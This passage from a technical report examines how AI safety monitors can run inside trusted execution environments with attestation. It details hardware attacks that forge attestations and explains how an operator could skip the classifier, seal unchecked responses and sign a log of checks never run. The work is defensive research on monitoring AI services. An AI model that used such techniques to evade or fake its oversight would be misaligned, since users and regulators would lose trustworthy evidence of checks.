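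Verified versions of other components are appearing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used Verus to build Atmosphere, a complete microkernel with about 6,000 lines of executable code. A microkernel leaves drivers and file systems to separate programs, so a gate running on one would also need some of those programs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company writes new cryptographic code for Windows and Azure in safe Rust and then verifies it. A gate needs a cryptographic library like this for its seals and encrypted connections.

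AI may also reduce the work of writing proofs. *KVerus* (2026) presents a system that generates proofs for Rust code, and *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. A computer checks each proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. People still have to read the specification, which is about 6,500 lines long in VeriSMo, and decide whether it describes the security they want.

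### Amazon's verified isolation engine

Amazon has brought formal verification into a commercial cloud. The Nitro Hypervisor has isolated AWS customers' virtual machines from each other since 2017, but it also contains device drivers and business logic, which made formally verifying it impractical. AWS therefore moved the isolation into a small new component beneath it, the Nitro Isolation Engine. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can no longer directly access their memory and registers. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one. OpenSSH divides its work between child and monitor in much the same way.

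AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For confidentiality, the proof considers two states of the machine, *s* and *t*, that look identical to an observer. After any step they must still look identical:

*s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t)*

A program breaks this rule if it sets a public register according to the value of a private one, because the observer can then work out the private value. The proof makes an exception for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release.

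The engine became available in 2026 on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proof covers only the engine, and not yet all of it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced 260,000 lines of models and proofs and wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". By 2026 the total had grown to 330,000 lines, but a conference abstract from that year by Becker, Chong and colleagues says the proof covers only the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. It does not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Heckler targeted different hardware, but it shows that attackers can exploit interrupts.

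The proof also assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS's announcements give the size of the proof but not the size of the program. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would let them check whether the specification is adequate.

An enclave on AWS is a virtual machine, so this work should also strengthen the boundary around a monitor in a Nitro enclave. But the announcements don't mention enclaves, and machines with older processors don't have the engine. A verifier also has to trust Amazon to run the verified version, because the measurements that users of Jin and colleagues' system can compare cover only the enclave's own image.

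### One monitor built two ways

Suppose an operator runs a gate and a log writer on an Intel machine, with the classifier in a second TEE that signs its verdicts. The operator could put the gate and log writer in a container on a full Linux confidential VM, or run them as one program on Gramine-TDX. The table assumes that the gate and log writer total 5,000 lines of code. Its figure for container software comes from *SEED*, by Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, which puts the widely used programs Docker and containerd at more than 2 million lines.

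| Part of the trusted computing base | Full Linux confidential VM | Minimal enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and log writer | 5,000 lines | 5,000 lines |
| Kernel | 2,046,000 lines, 1,098 input points | 57,000 lines, 177 input points |
| Container software | Over 2,000,000 lines | None |
| File system and network code | Inside, as part of the kernel | On the host, outside the trusted base |
| Cryptographic and other libraries | Trusted | Trusted |
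| Start-up firmware | TDVF, a full virtual BIOS | TD-Shim, a minimal one |
| Intel's TDX module | Trusted | Trusted |
| Processor and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted |
| Intel's attestation service and keys | Trusted | Trusted |
| Compiler and build tools | Trusted | Trusted |

The parts with line counts add up to

*5,000 + 2,046,000 + 2,000,000 ≈ 4.05 million lines*

for the full VM, and

*5,000 + 57,000 = 62,000 lines*

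for the minimal enclave, about 65 times fewer. Without container software, the full VM would still have 33 times as many lines as the enclave.

The count of 62,000 lines is too low because it excludes libraries. Kuvaiskii and colleagues state that about 90% of their code is reused when libraries and tools are included. The new code has 17,000 lines, which implies a total of roughly 170,000, although some of the tools never run inside the TEE. A team could review that much code with effort, and proofs for the cryptographic library would reduce the work.

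However the software is divided, the processor, its firmware and the attestation service must still be trusted. A processor flaw that reveals the sealing key defeats both versions. A Nitro enclave relies on Amazon's components instead of Intel's. AWS lists the main ones as the Nitro cards, which handle storage and networking, a security chip that protects the server's firmware, and the hypervisor. In every version, the client's own software and whoever publishes the expected measurement must also be trusted.

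The classifier needs its own limit on trusted code. If it uses a GPU, that limit will probably be much higher than the gate's, so an operator who has shrunk the gate to 62,000 lines may still depend on millions of lines for the classifier's verdict.

### The case for keeping everything inside

Jarkas and colleagues object to moving code out of the TEE. When a file system moves to the host, a possible attacker handles calls that used to stay inside the protected memory. In an Iago attack, the host's kernel answers such a call with a false value that causes the protected program to harm itself. The host can also see which calls the program makes and when, which may reveal what it is doing. Layers such as Veil's avoid some of these problems, but each crossing between layers takes time, and developers have to recheck the data that passes through.

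The SEED system keeps the application, the container software and the kernel inside an AMD confidential VM and shrinks each of them. One 22 MB file holds a trimmed Linux kernel, a standard C library and a container runtime, which is the program that starts containers. SEED's developers give 690 MB as the size of a typical confidential VM. They cut the main library of an existing runtime from 26,529 lines to 14,708 by removing functions that a machine with a single customer doesn't need. Operators can load standard containers after attestation, and SEED measures each program before it runs. Web servers running in SEED reached at least 95% of their normal throughput.

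Jarkas and colleagues describe SEED's 22 MB as small enough to audit line by line. That seems optimistic. The Firecracker kernel has more than a million lines in 27 MB, so SEED probably still has several hundred thousand lines.

SEED's assumptions are a bigger problem for a safety monitor than its size. Its containers run with the kernel's own privileges. SEED also removes seccomp, the Linux filter for system calls, on the assumption that a TEE with one customer contains no hostile process. But a safety monitor constantly reads text from attackers, and a bug in its parser could let them take over one of its processes. KNOX, by contrast, depends on seccomp to restrain an agent's tools. SEED and Gramine-TDX both treat attacks through the application as out of scope, but Gramine-TDX at least runs the application in user mode, separate from its kernel.

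The objection to splitting is strongest for programs that need a lot from the host, such as those that constantly open files and connections. The host can return a false answer to any of these requests, and developers have to anticipate every one. A gate needs little more than a channel for encrypted messages and a place to store encrypted records. For a gate, as for the gateway built by Xie and colleagues, moving code to the host removes far more risk than it adds.

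A small classifier that runs on the processor in its own TEE is a better match for SEED. The classifier needs large libraries and model files, and its developers update it often, which standard containers make easier.

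## How far can an attestation of the monitor be trusted?

A verifier relies on the processor to sign a true measurement, however small the gate is. Since December 2024, researchers have published at least ten attacks on the hardware behind these signatures, and seven of them produced forged attestations. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, while others need only control of its software.

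### Attacks on the memory

Intel's early enclaves, built for PCs, encrypted up to 512 MB of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain that Intel gave up some safeguards to protect a terabyte on servers. The encryption is now deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The processor also no longer checks that memory holds the latest value written to it. AMD's confidential VMs have the same two weaknesses. An attacker can exploit them with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

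Chuang and colleagues built an interposer setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 and used it to record encrypted memory traffic while Intel's own attestation software signed a report. By matching repeated ciphertexts, they recovered the key that Intel certifies for that machine, which was fully up to date. With this key, they could sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer, without a TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so a language-model service passed both the Intel and NVIDIA checks while running unprotected. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM.

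The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. The essay puts WireTap, an earlier attack on servers with older DDR4 memory, at under 45 minutes.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the missing check on whether memory is current. The researchers built an interposer from $159 worth of parts that drops selected writes, so the processor continues with old data. On Intel TDX, they started their own confidential VM, which could have contained any backdoor, and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's module then signed the false measurement. TDX's stronger optional memory protection doesn't prevent this.

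Firmware can stop some memory attacks but not others. BadRAM used less than $10 of equipment to make a memory module appear larger than it was, so that two addresses led to the same memory (Security Boulevard, *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM*, 2024). AMD's firmware now checks for such duplicates at start-up and, as Asad and colleagues note, reports the result in the attestation. Battering RAM evades start-up checks with a $50 interposer that behaves normally at first and redirects addresses later (The Hacker News, 2025).

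### Attacks through the host's software

Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. AMD's design treats the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, as untrusted, yet both help to set up the hardware. The Fabricked and Mior attacks interfere while the chip prepares the table that records which software may use each page of memory. They leave part of the table unprotected, but the chip still reports a successful start.

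In a test of the Mior attack, researchers at ETH Zurich copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious one, and the chip signed reports that described the harmless VM. In another test, they switched a protected VM into debugging mode and read and changed its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts (The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026)). The Fabricked attack achieved similar results in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD fixed the flaw Fabricked exploited, but Mior uses a different one.

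Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went after the secret from which an AMD chip derives its signing keys. The chip starts from a root secret, *s_255*, and computes

*s_(v−1) = H(s_v)*

where *H* is a hash function and *v* is a firmware version. Firmware of version *v* can work out the secrets of older versions but not of newer ones. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to impersonate a patched machine. Shen and Qin recovered the root secret itself from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, called Milan, using software alone. Anyone who holds that secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so demanding recent firmware no longer helps.

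AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That is a weak answer, since AMD introduced the versioned keys to limit the damage from flaws in old firmware. A cautious verifier would reject reports from Milan processors.

| Attack | Access needed | Main products affected | What it yields | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | Memory module; in some cases only host software | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged attestations, altered VMs | Firmware fix |
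| WireTap, September 2025 | Interposer, DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Interposer, DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Corrupted or replayed memory; on SGX, access to attestation keys | Out of scope (Intel) |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Interposer, DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation key; keys inside AMD VMs | Out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Attacker's code inside the VM | Microcode fix in 2025 |
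| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged attestations, memory access | Firmware fix |
| BadFuse, by Shen and Qin, May 2026 | Host software and firmware | AMD Milan | Root secret, forged attestations | No action |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Interposer, DDR5 | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | Forged TDX attestations, memory access | Out of scope |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Register contents, including keys | Microcode fix; platform firmware planned for November |
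| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged attestations, memory access | Firmware fix; platform firmware planned for December |

Vendors usually repair attacks that need only software and decline to repair those that need an interposer. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel had already placed WireTap and Battering RAM outside the protection its memory encryption offers, while conceding that both can reach SGX's attestation keys. Both companies took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption, so existing servers will remain vulnerable until they are retired.

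The connection protocol also checks which software is running but not which machine it is on. A host can therefore show a client one machine's attestation and connect the client to another, so that the client verifies a sound server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. Putting the TEE's key into its attestation is supposed to prevent this, but a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented it (SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026)). The weakness affects Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

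### What a forged attestation does to a monitor

In a confidential chat service, an attacker who reads a TEE's memory obtains the conversations that pass through that machine, which is serious but limited to those conversations. A stolen attestation key lets an operator skip the monitor entirely. The operator can publish a report with the expected measurement, attach its own sealing key, and seal responses that no classifier has scored. It can also sign a log of checks that never took place. The forged evidence will pass every test that a client or auditor runs on it.

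Because the forged reports can come from any computer, one extracted key could be used for a whole data centre. A verifier might notice thousands of machines reporting the same chip identity, but only if someone compares those identities across many clients. Published checkpoints limit backdating, since an operator who steals a key in June can't make a false history match the log values it published in May.

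For a monitor, a leak alone can lead to forgery, because the gate's memory holds the sealing key. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM's registers, though the researchers had modified the VM's kernel to pause at the right moment. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that StackWarp can recover a private key from a single faulty signature. A host could use such methods to obtain the key that signs a safety log. A stolen sealing key works only until the gate restarts and generates a new one, but a stolen attestation key works until the manufacturer revokes it.

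### Who could carry out these attacks

A TEE remains a strong barrier against an outside attacker who has broken into vLLM, and against an agent that has escaped its sandbox but is still inside a virtual machine. Neither can install an interposer, and neither controls the hypervisor. To control it, they would first have to break out into the host, and Fabricked and Mior would also require control of the BIOS.

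A dishonest administrator at a cloud provider may already control the hypervisor and the BIOS. That is enough for several of these attacks on an unpatched AMD server, so it matters that the client checks the firmware version. To install an interposer, an attacker would have to get into the building. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, but an insider who gets past them needs only minutes to install the device.

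An AI company with its own data centre has unrestricted physical access to its servers. It can take as long as it likes over an attack, choose the most vulnerable machine and deliberately leave it unpatched. The attestation is therefore weakest against the operator, even though its main purpose is to check on the operator. An AI company that rents its servers would need the hosting provider's help to touch the hardware.

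Most attestations don't identify who has custody of the machine, which a verifier would want to know. According to the same essay, reports from Google's TDX and SEV-SNP machines include no Google signature confirming that the hardware is in Google's buildings. Someone could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and obtain a report that looks the same. Microsoft's Azure adds its own certificate, and Amazon signs every Nitro attestation. Intel has published a format that lets whoever houses a processor sign to confirm that they house it, but the tools had not shipped when the essay appeared.

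Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors known to be in physically secure places. For safety monitors, a regulator could keep a list of accepted processors and include only those housed by an independent company. The regulator would then have to trust that company not to collude with the operator.

Another remedy is to depend on more than one manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several vendors' TEEs, so that each party can choose whose attestation to trust. Similarly, a gate could run on both an AMD machine and an Intel machine, and the client could accept a response only with a seal from each. A forger would then have to break both machines. The cost would roughly double, and users would lose some privacy, since breaking either machine would expose the prompts.

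### From source code to measurement

Even a genuine attestation only identifies a program, so a client that recognizes the hash still needs a reason to think the program is any good.

A reproducible build connects the hash to source code that people can read. The developer publishes the code together with an exact recipe for compiling it, and anyone who follows the recipe gets the same file to the last byte. Xie and colleagues turn this into a procedure for users of their gateway, which they call Audit, Reproduce, Pin, Attest:

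1. The user, or the user's coding agent, reads the source code.
2. They build it with the published recipe and compute its measurement.
3. They store the measurement in the client software.
4. The client compares it with the attestation before it sends anything.

An attestation can be checked without a central auditor, but every component in the measured image has to be reproducible, and commercial clouds often don't meet this requirement. The essay on permissionless TEEs reports that Google signs the firmware of its confidential VMs and publishes the binary, but not the source code. Microsoft has published the source code for the equivalent layer in Azure but offers no way to confirm that the running copy was built from it.

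Inputs that the measurement doesn't cover can still compromise the monitor. When a virtual machine (VM) starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, which can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs. The BadAML attack uses these programs to reach the VM's private memory. According to the essay, Google's cloud supplies the tables through an unmeasured channel. A host could therefore insert a backdoor into a monitor even if its published code has no flaws and its measurement is correct.

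Most users will never rebuild a release themselves, but a public register of releases lets them benefit from the few who do. The developer enters each release's measurement in an append-only log, and clients refuse any measurement that isn't there. The log issues one proof that a given entry is present and another that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. If an operator prepared a special version of the gate for one customer, it would have to list that version publicly, or the customer's client would reject it. The developer can still publish a bad release, but outsiders can find it and the developer can't later deny it.

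### Weekly updates

Attackers keep finding new wordings, so an operator may want to update its classifier every week. If the measurement covers the classifier's weights, clients have to approve a new value after each update, and they will soon do so without checking.

If the TEE reports the weights' hash separately from the code's, the gate's code might change only twice a year and get a careful review each time. Clients compare the weights' hash with a signed list that is kept up to date, so whoever signs the list is part of the trusted computing base. If the operator signs it, the client learns only that the operator approves of its own classifier. An outside auditor's signature is more informative, provided the auditor can test a new version within days.

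Each approval on the list also needs an end date, and the client needs a reliable clock to check it. A register includes every version ever released, so an operator could otherwise go back to last year's classifier, with its known gaps, without forging anything.

A waiting period gives outsiders time to examine a new version of the classifier, but it leaves the service exposed. The operator can reduce this conflict by running the old and new classifiers together during the review and blocking any response that either one flags. The new classifier can then add refusals but can't remove any. During the overlap, the operator pays for two classifiers and has to accept the false alarms of both.

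The hardware needs updates as well. AMD lists firmware for Mior dated August 12, 2026, but did not plan to give server makers the complete platform update until December. A client that requires the newest version may find few servers to connect to, but if it allows older versions, it may accept a forged report.

### Open or secret classifiers

Anyone can inspect an open classifier such as Jin and colleagues' guardrail, but they can also use a private copy to find harmful text that gets through. If the weights are secret, outsiders have to experiment on the live service, where the operator can count their attempts and suspend users.

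*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar problem. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals and keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. Applicants who appeal still need to know that the agency applied the declared rules to the text they submitted. In the proposed design, each evaluation produces a signed record with hashes of the original file and the cleaned-up text, the measurement of the model and rules, the time, and the result. An appeals board compares the measurement with that of the approved version without revealing the rules to the applicant.

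Bicakci notes that the record proves the approved model and rules processed the unmodified input, but not that the decision was fair. The submitted file is also cleaned up outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat that step and compare the hashes. Otherwise, the agency could remove a paragraph undetected before the model processes the file.

Secrecy protects the agency in this example because the agency holds the secret and is defending itself against applicants. It gives no such protection if the operator is the suspect. An operator that holds the weights can search them for gaps for as long as it likes, unless they are encrypted and an outside key broker releases the decryption key only to an attested TEE.

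For most services, it is probably best to publish the gate and keep the classifier secret. The gate is short enough to read, and publishing it gives attackers little help. Reading a classifier's weights reveals little, so people learn about it mainly by testing it, which an auditor can do under confidentiality. The public then depends on the auditor's competence and independence. If the classifier were open, many outsiders could repeat the tests, and one of them might find a flaw that the auditor missed. An open classifier is therefore better where the main fear is hidden censorship or surveillance rather than clever misuse.

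### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for a model provider that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its tests. The auditor first agrees on the test code and data with a regulator. A TEE then starts from a public image and attests a fresh encryption key. The provider uses this key to upload the model, and the auditor uses it to upload the tests. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox so that hidden code in either upload can't tamper with the result. It releases only one overall score, and a signed statement linking that score to the model and the tests goes into a public log.

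When a user later sends a prompt to the audited model, the answer comes with an attestation linking the model, its score, the prompt and the answer. A user who gets a harmful answer from a model with a good score can show the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through its compressed Llama model in the enclave. On a set of real user conversations, the model produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

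The paper's summary puts the cost at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure is too low. It compares the GPU with an unprotected processor, and the paper's own prices per token put the enclave at about 48 times the GPU's cost. The sums are still small. At 1.84 tokens per second, a test that processes 100,000 tokens takes

*100,000 ÷ 1.84 ≈ 54,000 seconds*

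or about 15 hours, and costs less than six dollars. An auditor could repeat it for every weekly release. Larger tests would need a confidential GPU, with which Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times.

The paper, published in 2025 before TEE.fail, assumes that memory encryption stops attackers with physical access. Interposers have since undermined that assumption on Intel and AMD machines. The prototype depends on Amazon instead, and its designers acknowledge that all parties must trust the hardware vendor.

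### Who does the checking?

The Telegram demonstration requires users to check the attestation by hand, which few will do. Software such as Cohere's proxy can check it for every session, but someone still has to choose the expected measurement. If the operator writes the client app and updates it remotely, the operator controls both the evidence and the software that checks it. A client written by someone else that takes the expected measurements from a public register avoids this problem.

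Expert attention is scarce even at the largest companies. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, the push for transparency about Google's confidential-VM firmware came mostly from one engineer, who left in 2025 with much of the planned work unfinished. An AI service that promises attested monitoring should be able to name the people outside the company who rebuild its releases and read the changes, and a regulator could ask it to pay for their work.

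### What the law requires

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority supervises the work, helps to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can suspend the testing if nobody can reduce those risks effectively. Afterwards it writes an exit report on the activities and results and, if the company asks, provides written proof of what the company successfully did. The company can use these documents as evidence that its system complies with the Act.

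The article doesn't mention trusted hardware or attestation, and neither does Article 12, on automatic logging. A company could satisfy both with ordinary logs that its own staff control. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers and doesn't require attested monitoring either.

Attested records could still be useful in a sandbox. Article 57 protects companies from administrative fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Records like KNOX's could help a company prove that it kept to the plan, and the authority could make them a condition of taking part. The authority would then have to decide which processors to accept, how recent their firmware must be and who may house the machines, since a company that tests on its own servers has the physical access needed to install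 an interposer.
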